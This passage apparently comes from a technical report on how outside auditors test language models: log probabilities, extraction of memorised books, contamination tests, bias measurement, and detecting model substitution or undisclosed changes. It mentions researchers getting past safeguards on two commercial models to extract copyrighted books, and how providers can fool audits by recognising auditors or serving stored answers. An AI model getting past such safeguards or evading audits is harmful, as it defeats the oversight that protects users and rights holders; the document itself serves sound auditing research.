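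Auditors should also use log probabilities to cover more wordings of a request before refining the estimate for any one of them. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering one request for help in spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance of answering an innocent rewording of it. An auditor who measured only the first figure, however precisely, would have learned very little about the model.

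### Memorised text

In audits for memorised text the auditor knows exactly which words she is looking for. That makes them the best case for log probabilities.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They slid a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which is high for 50 tokens because it requires an average of about 87% per token. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows. Computing the probabilities for the book takes one run per window, whereas detecting a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 3,000 replies per window,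 or 81 million in total.

The results varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B could continue passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with a probability of at least 1%, and passages covering 43% of the book with a probability of at least one half. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by a writer suing Meta, the share at the 1% level was 0.4%. The same model reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from the training collection that included these books. An audit that reported only this average would have missed how much of *Harry Potter* the model could reproduce. As a check, the researchers tested a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵.

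Exact matching still undercounts memorised passages because it misses near-copies, such as a page reproduced with one comma changed. A passage has an enormous number of possible near-copies, and estimating their combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 replies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) follows the most probable continuations token by token and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the combined probability, using about as much computation as generating 20 replies. The method raised the share of Wikipedia passages found to be extractable from one model, OLMo 2 32B, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

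Auditors of commercial models have had to work without log probabilities or logit bias. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the text of the models' replies. They first had to get past safeguards on two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the initial attempts to get each model started.

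| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

A 9,000-word passage from a novel is enough to prove, without log probabilities, that a model has memorised the book and will reproduce it, and at these prices almost anyone can afford the test. Low recovery figures are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 began refusing at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% reflects the refusals and doesn't show how much of the book it had memorised. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results because the settings differed between models.

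Log probabilities can also support claims that a model has memorised text it would almost never produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a passage's probability means little until the auditor compares it with the probabilities of similar text from outside the training data. If the passage scores higher than all of 99 such controls, the auditor can claim memorisation with a false-positive rate of 1%. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the controls had such low probabilities that the threshold for memorisation fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far too low for an auditor to find such a passage by sampling.

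The comparison also exposes weak claims. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token Wikipedia passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from within it, because short phrases are predictable. Auditors who see only a model's replies need controls just as much, and they should use long passages.

How much these tiny probabilities matter depends on the purpose of the audit. A passage that the model would generate with probability 10⁻²⁰ is evidence for a court deciding whether the model contains a copy of a book, but it is irrelevant to whether users will obtain the book. Cooper and colleagues themselves propose to reserve the term "extractable" for text that a realistic number of queries will almost certainly produce.

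### Contamination and membership

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, in which case a high score may show recall instead of ability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the order of the questions. A benchmark's published file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. The auditor compares the file's log probability in its published order with its log probability after each of many random shuffles. If the published order has a higher log probability than all of 99 shuffles, the chance of that result without contamination is 1%.

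The test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and on files that had appeared only a few times in training. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in the public models audited. But despite the "black box" in the paper's title, the test requires the model to score long texts supplied by the auditor. It also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions or trained on paraphrases. An auditor who sees only the model's replies can give it half a question and check whether it supplies the rest, but this catches only heavy memorisation.

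Log probabilities have a poor record at membership inference, the task of determining whether a given document was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested several methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. In most settings, the methods barely beat random guessing. Some apparent successes came from comparing training text with newer text, so the methods were detecting a document's date rather than whether it was in the training data.

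Membership inference fails for the same reason that the average extraction rate was so low. A large model is trained on most documents about once and retains no measurable trace of each one. The exceptions are texts that appeared many times in the training data, such as famous novels, and whole files of questions, which give the auditor thousands of tokens to pool. A high score with proper controls is good evidence that a text was in the training data. Because a low score doesn't show that a text was absent, an auditor who needs to clear a developer of using a particular document has to see the developer's records.

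### Bias and calibration

Log probabilities let an auditor testing for bias compare answers that the model rarely gives. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, then compared the probabilities of words that might describe the writer, such as adjectives and occupations. The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted its speakers more often (68.7% against 62.1%) and sentenced them to death more often (27.7% against 22.8%), although the prompts never mentioned race.

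The comparison needs a probability for every word on the researchers' list. These probabilities were easy to get from open models such as GPT-2, but OpenAI's interface restrictions often made this impossible for GPT-4, so the researchers had to modify their method for some experiments. If an interface returns only the most likely tokens, the auditor misses any adjective that ranks below them for both groups, even one that is ten times as probable for one group as for the other.

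Log probabilities also help auditors measure common answers. In the hiring audit, the error in the overall rate came partly from differences between CVs and partly from randomness in each reply. Suppose the probability of a Yes averages 0.665 and has a variance of 0.02 across CVs. A single text reply per CV has a total variance of 0.223, nearly all of it from randomness in the reply. With log probabilities, the auditor reads the probability of a Yes directly and only the 0.02 remains, so she needs about an eleventh as many CVs for the same precision. Charnock and colleagues make the same argument for capability estimates, which auditors often base on multiple-choice questions.

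A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, an auditor with log probabilities can measure the model's confidence with one query per question. OpenAI used log probabilities in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) to show that the final stages of training had damaged the model's calibration. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074. An auditor without log probabilities could ask each question a hundred times and count how often the model gives each answer. She could also ask the model how sure it is, but the confidence it states may differ from how it answers.

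### Logit bias as a measuring tool

An auditor who receives no log probabilities can still measure an improbable token if she may set a logit bias. At a temperature of 1, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ. If its true probability is p and it now appears with probability q, then

q / (1 − q) = eᵇ · p / (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = q / (eᵇ(1 − q) + q)

Suppose an auditor adds 10 to the logit of a token she has never seen in the model's replies, and the token now makes up half of them. The bias multiplies the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, so its true probability is 0.5 / (22,026 × 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.000045. She needs about 400 replies to measure this probability to within 10%, and each can be a single token long. Without the bias, she would need about 2.2 million replies.

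The method works best when q is near one half. If the token appears in 99% of replies, she needs about 10,000 replies for the same precision, so she should first try a few values of b. At a temperature T other than 1, the formula needs b/T in place of b. The method also fails if the software discards unlikely tokens before it applies the bias, because a discarded token will never appear, however large b is.

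Logit bias affects every position in a reply, so an auditor can use it to measure only one token at a time. Adding prefill lets her measure whole passages, and for many passages prefill alone is enough. To measure the ten-token sentence, she supplies its first few tokens, counts how often the next one follows, and repeats this at each position. With 400 one-token replies at each of the ten positions, she can estimate the probability of 6 in a million to within about 25%. This takes 4,000 short queries and no log probabilities, whereas waiting for the full sentence to appear once would take 500,000 queries. She needs logit bias only at positions where the next token is rare.

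By this reckoning, an interface that withholds log probabilities but accepts prefill and logit bias is inconvenient for an auditor, and one that refuses all three leaves her with counting whole replies. (Providers have their own reasons for refusing, among them that outsiders have used log probabilities and logit bias together to work out parts of a model's internal design.)

### Hidden reasoning

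The experiments described so far that used log probabilities all measured replies without a reasoning trace. An answer's log probability is conditional on the trace before it, so an auditor of a reasoning model still has to average over many traces. How many samples the log probabilities save her depends on how strongly each trace determines the answer.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering Yes after half of its traces and a 10% chance after the other half. Counting answers gives a variance of 0.25 per query. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.16, so the auditor needs about a third fewer queries. If the chances are instead 99.9% and 0.1%, averaging gives a variance of 0.249 and saves almost no queries. The second case is probably closer to the truth for most questions, because the answer is usually almost settled by the end of a long trace. Calibration tests have the same problem.

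The uncertainty is worse for rare behaviour. If every trace leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, an auditor can detect this with one query that returns the log probability of that answer. If instead one trace in 100,000 leads to a harmful answer with near certainty, log probabilities save her none of the 300,000 queries she would need with text alone. She can't tell which situation she is in from a few reassuring log probabilities.

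Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling can, in principle, treat the trace and the answer as a single long output and correct for the probability of both. But that requires the probability of every token in the trace, which an outsider can't compute if the provider hides the trace. Length is another obstacle. If the second model makes each token 1% more likely than the first does, the correction over a trace of 10,000 tokens is a factor of about 10⁴³.

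Scoring an answer as if the model had given it without a reasoning trace isn't a solution either, because for a model that always reasons, this would measure behaviour that no user encounters. A logit bias has a similar defect if the software also applies it to the trace, because it then changes the reasoning along with the answer.

### Which audits need them

Log probabilities matter most when the auditor can specify in advance the exact words to look for. Tests for memorised passages too improbable to sample, and contamination tests based on the order of benchmark questions, both require scoring text that the auditor supplies. Sampling can't replace this on any realistic budget. Both kinds of test also avoid most of the problems that reasoning causes, provided the software can score text without a reasoning trace before it, because they measure what the model has stored rather than how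 it behaves.

Log probabilities are useful but replaceable when a model gives short answers without reasoning first. They make studies of bias, calibration and multiple-choice performance many times cheaper, and they let a university group afford to forecast rare replies. They also make it cheaper to detect when a provider has changed a model without notice. Some researchers have used them to look for signs of lying.

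Log probabilities and logit bias add almost nothing to tests of what an AI agent can do. An attempt to break into a network, for example, involves thousands of tokens and the responses of other software, and the auditor judges it by whether it succeeds. Nor do they help with safety classifiers, which are separate models with their own probabilities. For open-ended traits such as flattery, the auditor has to read the replies or have another model read them.

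An agreement to provide "log probabilities" may therefore be of little use to an auditor. If it covers only the tokens that the model samples, she can't run either of the two audits that depend on log probabilities, so she should explicitly ask for the scoring of text she supplies.

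## How can an auditor tell which model is answering?

An audit result applies only to the model that gave the replies, and the name in the query doesn't establish which model that was. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company fixed a fault in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images, but it kept the same model names. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An auditor who tested the models on images on 24 September would have measured weaker performance than customers were getting two days later, and without the notice she would have had no reason to suspect the difference.

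Providers deliberately change which model some names refer to. The name chat-latest, for example, points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it at least four times between June and November 2026. OpenAI's notices give the dates but don't describe what changed. Other changes reach users by accident or through misconduct. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

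Providers also reroute individual requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a safety classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5, the company's apps rerun it on the older Opus 4.8 and stay on that model for the rest of the conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The API refuses a flagged request unless the customer has set up a fallback. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The model field in the API's response logs showed the switch, and repeated flags could reroute everything an account sent.

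Rerouting affects auditors more than most customers because tests of dangerous capabilities contain the requests that classifiers are designed to detect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5. On one benchmark of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 took over midway. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the response. The testing company Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

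How an auditor scores refused tasks can change the result substantially. Suppose Fable 5 accepts 65% of the tasks and solves 80% of those, while Opus 4.8 answers the rest and solves half. The score is 69.5% if the auditor counts Opus 4.8's answers and 52% if she counts refusals as failures. Neither is what Fable 5 would have scored if it had attempted every task. To avoid mixing models unknowingly, she should save the model field and the reason each reply ended, and leave fallbacks off. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute), does this by default and records the refusal.

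### Comparing two sets of replies

Labels help only if the provider reports them correctly. An auditor can check independently by comparing the replies she receives with replies from a model she trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test to check companies that host open models, because these companies can save money by compressing the weights.

The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to her own copy of the published model, with the same settings, several times each. For any two replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which they have the same token. She then averages this count over pairs of host replies (H), over pairs of replies from her own copy (R), and over mixed pairs (M), and computes

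D = H + R − 2M

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, and D is close to zero. Suppose two host replies share 12 of 50 tokens on average, two of her own replies also share 12, and mixed pairs share only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. She can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this result. She pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes D, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

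With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting each model offered by each provider as one endpoint. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have.

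A significant result doesn't identify the cause, which could be compression, a hidden system prompt or a bug. For a closed model, the auditor has no trusted copy, so she can only compare new replies with ones she collected earlier from the same provider. She can then detect a change in the model since that time, but she can't tell whether the earlier replies came from the advertised model.

### Watching for changes every hour

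A dollar per test is cheap for a single audit but expensive for continuous monitoring. Testing with log probabilities costs almost nothing. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors send a model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely options for it. Other customers' requests affect the rounding, so the values vary between identical queries and the method compares averages.

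For each token i, let āᵢ be its average log probability in an earlier batch of queries and b̄ᵢ its average in a later one. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method fills in the lowest value on that list, since the token's own value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average shift over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If one token's value moves from −0.40 to −0.45 and another's from −1.40 to −1.30, S is (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. A permutation test, as before, shows whether the fluctuations alone could produce this value. One query an hour for a year is 8,760 queries, which cost $0.14 in total at GPT-4.1's prices.

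The researchers tested the method on altered copies of five small open models. It could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning, but did much worse with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S rose above 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 changes, 34 of them in open models. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers, replied that they could not share details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

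The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a report that takes three months to publish has about a one in five chance of describing an endpoint that has since changed. But providers differed widely. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

In 2025, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, the same group developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe. It relies on inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the first token of the reply. If their logits differ by d and no other token matters, the softmax formula gives the leading token a probability of

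p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, and an auditor would need about 600,000 replies from before the update and another 600,000 from after it to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, and a few replies are enough. An input for which one token is clearly the most likely is useless at low temperatures, because the model picks that token both before and after the update.

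The researchers find near-ties by trial and error. They send thousands of very short inputs three times each at a temperature of 0 and keep those that yield more than one first token. The same rounding errors that make replies hard to repeat expose these near-ties. The researchers sample five of these border inputs 50 times each as a baseline, then send each one three times in every later check. If the model hasn't changed, an input evenly split between two tokens will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, and all five such inputs will do so in about one in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks would therefore produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait and see whether a shift lasts.

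The table compares the methods on altered open models. The last column gives the chance that a method assigns a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from the group's two papers, which used slightly different sets of models.

| Method | What it needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
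| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | Temperature of 0 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Gao and colleagues' test, at temperature 0 | Temperature of 0 | $67 | 0.88 |
| Repeated algebra benchmark | Text | $332 | 0.88 |

In a live trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. The host had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who hadn't read the notice would have kept using the old name.

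A separate search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but the researchers had chosen those endpoints for their low price. Both methods are hard to apply to the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, accepts no custom temperature and doesn't let customers switch its reasoning off. B3IT can work with a reasoning model if it can read the first word of the trace, but it failed on two endpoints that hid the trace. When the trace is hidden, an auditor has to go back to comparing longer replies, which costs far more.

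Neither method identifies the cause of a change, and a provider that knows the test inputs could defeat either by returning stored answers. A sensible audit would run one of them before, during and after the main tests, and repeat part of those tests if it detects a change.

### Detecting a substitute in the mix

A reseller that wants to save money may, from the start, serve a different model than the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to commercial models in countries where the developers don't. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited three in depth. They sent specially designed questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check.

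A researcher who audited a model through a shadow API might have blamed or cleared the wrong company. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. On safety tests, some shadow endpoints scored lower for harmfulness than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is probabilistic evidence and doesn't prove which model answered or that the seller meant to deceive.

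Simpler checks perform badly against a provider that carefully hides a model substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of compressed versions, but the classifiers were only about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Asking the model to identify itself also fails, because models can rarely state their own size correctly and a system prompt can tell them to give another name. Benchmark tests can be evaded too, because the provider can recognise well-known questions and send only those to the genuine model.

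Mixing is the cheapest evasion. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of replies with those of a compressed model, the test from Gao and colleagues detected it about as often as it raised false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed. If the provider substitutes a share ε of replies, and each substituted reply gives itself away with probability q, the auditor needs

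m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries to keep the chance of missing every telltale reply below δ. For a small model compressed from 16 bits to 4, the best prompt gave q = 0.42. With a tenth of replies substituted and δ at 5%, m is about 72. That is a minimum, since the test also flags about 5% of honest replies. A poorly chosen prompt gave q = 0.06, which is hardly above that false-alarm rate.

*API-TAIL*, a method that the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, copes better with mixtures. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default system prompts, and these choices shift all of a host's replies in much the same way. A substitute instead adds individual replies that look odd. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore runs each reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising its tokens are:

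z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, meaning its negative log probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model. If a reply's total surprise is 110, the expected total is 80 and the standard deviation is 8, then z is 3.75. The method next finds the single temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's legitimate choices. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate configurations of the model would usually produce.

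In tests on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. But when requests used the provider's default settings, it almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the same model from the developer's own platform. Even at 25% substitution, it detected that release only 7% of the time. Like Token-DiFR, the method needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

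### When the provider recognises the auditor

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Research on "fairwashing" drops that assumption and studies systems that appear fair during an audit but discriminate the rest of the time.

Regulators often require a company to open a special interface for auditors, so the company controls both the system and the answers auditors see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect a manipulation that satisfies the fairness test. If any set of answers to the auditor's questions would pass, the company can return those answers, and they look exactly like the answers of a fair company. If no set would pass, every company fails, and the audit is pointless. More queries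 don't help, because they all go through the interface the company controls.

An auditor can compare the audit interface's answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the public product. The researchers simulated a system that predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, below a legal threshold of 80%. The company could make its audit interface pass by changing about a third of the negative answers for women. The public product didn't record gender, so the simulated auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. Wrong guesses alone would cause about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so a count well above that suggests manipulation. When the auditor used 127 of her 750 queries for these comparisons, she detected the manipulation 70% of the time. She must estimate the error rate of her guesses from outside data, because a company that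 supplied the figure could overstate it and make mismatches caused by manipulation look like wrong guesses.

The paper, since revised, cites a real discrepancy between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Such a discrepancy doesn't prove intent. An auditor of a language model would face the same difficulty, because a chat product has its own system prompt and filters, so its answers may differ from the API's for legitimate reasons. A cleaner test would compare the provider's official audit access with an ordinary paid API account, using identical prompts and settings. The test from Gao and colleagues applies directly to those two sets of replies and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

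An auditor can also test a model on cases whose correct answers she already knows. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. In the hiring example, the cases might be CVs that experienced recruiters have already rated. A company that falsifies its answers to look fair will disagree with the ratings more often than an honest one, which limits how much unfairness it can conceal. This works only while the cases are secret, because a company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that are both fair and plausible.

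A company may also behave honestly throughout the audit and switch models afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that the company must keep its answers to the questions the auditor asked, since she could ask them again, but can change all others. They show that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. Their proof covers yes-or-no classifiers, but large language models are flexible enough for the concern to apply. The auditor can respond by holding back some questions and asking them months later.

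Query-based tests cannot rule out every possibility. A provider that has identified an auditor's accounts can serve them the right model indefinitely, and the replies to those accounts don't show what other customers receive. Queries also cannot reveal a model that behaves differently only on inputs nobody has sent, or a change that was made and reversed between two checks.

### What providers could do

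Fixed snapshots are the simplest remedy, and the evidence suggests they can work. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, but they did find one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. However, a snapshot usually fixes only the weights, and the fault in GPT-6 Sol and Luna was in how images were encoded. To be useful for audits, a version name would have to cover everything that affects the reply, including the system prompt, filters and default settings.

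Providers also retire snapshots. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down four speech-transcription models six months later. After a shutdown, nobody outside the company can reproduce an audit or collect the replies needed to compare the old model with its successor. Keeping retired models available to auditors alone would cost much less than keeping them available to all customers, since the provider could load them only on request.

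Change logs cost even less. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, which summarizes both tracking papers, Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure. OpenAI set a good example in its notice about image encoding by naming the affected products and telling customers what to rerun, though it didn't report how much results had shifted. Logs are only as reliable as the company that writes them, so hourly monitoring by outsiders is a useful complement.

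A signed attestation would provide stronger evidence. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator can't alter. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor could record the hash of the model she tested, and customers could later check that the model answering them has the same hash. The weights would stay secret. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small Llama model, the sealed environment reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. The signature would have to cover each reply. Otherwise, the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

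A cryptographic proof can show that a given model produced a reply without requiring trust in the chip's manufacturer, but generating one takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based framework that aims to keep the overhead low. For now, hardware attestation looks more practical, but it needs the provider's cooperation, and a provider loses little by refusing because few customers ask for it.

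An auditor can use unannounced accounts without the provider's cooperation. She can buy access under ordinary customers' names, spread her queries over time and mix them with everyday requests, so that the provider can't easily single her out. This works poorly for the most sensitive audits. Anthropic, for example, requires organisations to apply for its verification programmes before it relaxes its cybersecurity or biology safeguards, so an auditor who wants to test the model with those safeguards relaxed has to identify herself first. She can still test the public model through anonymous accounts, but she would need an attestation or direct access to the developer's systems to establish that it is the same model she tested with the safeguards relaxed.

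## Why do the system prompt and conversation history matter?

An auditor who has confirmed which model is answering may still be testing the wrong product. In Anthropic's chat apps, the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics, poems or book passages, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the apps' prompts don't apply to the API. An auditor looking for memorised lyrics could therefore get different results from the app and the API. Testing the app would show what its users can obtain, while testing the API would give a better indication of what the model has memorised.

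Auditors need three separate permissions: to read the operator's system prompt, to write their own, and to send none. They need the operator's prompt to explain why a product behaves as it does. For example, a recruiting company might have told the model to prefer applicants without career breaks, and testing the model without that prompt wouldn't reveal this. Auditors need to write their own prompts to see how the model acts in a given role, and to send none to see what it does without instructions. Even then, they can't be sure the model received no instructions, because developers may add some that API customers can't see.

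### The API and the product

A chat product adds a system prompt, memories of earlier chats, tools such as web search, and routing between models. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of these features, except memory, which they switched off. Between March and May 2026, they put questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to the closest matching API models. They opened a new chat for each question and sent the question to the chatbot and the API model within seconds of each other.

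The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and their answers to the same question agreed 2.1 points more often across repeated runs. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the app's behavior through the API. They added system prompts that had circulated online and, in a smaller test, varied the temperature, top-p and reasoning settings. Some of these changes affected the scores, but they didn't reliably close the gap. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't disclose exactly which model version the app uses. The researchers also disabled memory and, where possible, tools, so an ordinary user's session probably differs from the API by more than they measured.

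On a single topic, API and web results can differ greatly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models validate pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, the API score was still 75, but 13 of 15 runs on the web scored zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web, with 36 compared with 15 through the API. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

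Testing the product directly is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to respect the providers' limits. At that pace, the 300,000 queries needed to look for a one-in-100,000 behaviour would take 250 days. A practical audit would run most of its tests through the API and repeat a sample of them in the product.

### How much a system prompt changes

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, asked six commercial models to describe 50 demographic groups to different audiences. In one condition the system prompt stated who the user was ("You are talking to" a socialist, for instance). In another, the user's own message did. For each described group j, they measured bias as the range of negative sentiment across audiences i:

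Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

If a model's description of centrists scores 0.7 for negativity when written for socialists, 0.1 when written for centrists, and in between for all other audiences, the bias is 0.6. Averaged over all groups, the bias was higher for five of the six models when the user's group was given in the system prompt than when the user stated it. The largest increase was 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When told in the system prompt that the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain an exploitative status quo. It gave a neutral description when the user herself said she was a socialist.

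Neumann and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the information was in the system prompt or the user's message. But their system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. That sentence could explain much of the bias. The experiment is good evidence that one hidden sentence can bias a model, but weaker evidence that position itself matters.

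Newer work separates two effects that a refusal rate mixes together. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested eight families of system prompts at three levels of clarity. The prompts mostly changed how willing models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. Signal detection theory, the source of this distinction, measures the second ability as

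d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of unsafe requests refused, F is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56. If a stricter prompt raises the two figures to 97% and 25%, d′ stays the same. An auditor who sent only unsafe requests would report an improvement, although the model had merely become more cautious about everything.

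The system prompt hardly affects some behaviours. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse long-term memories, found no systematic difference in results between system prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though it checked this on only 50 samples. Auditors can't tell in advance whether the system prompt will affect the behaviour they are testing, so they should run at least some of their tests under several system prompts.

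### Who publishes system prompts

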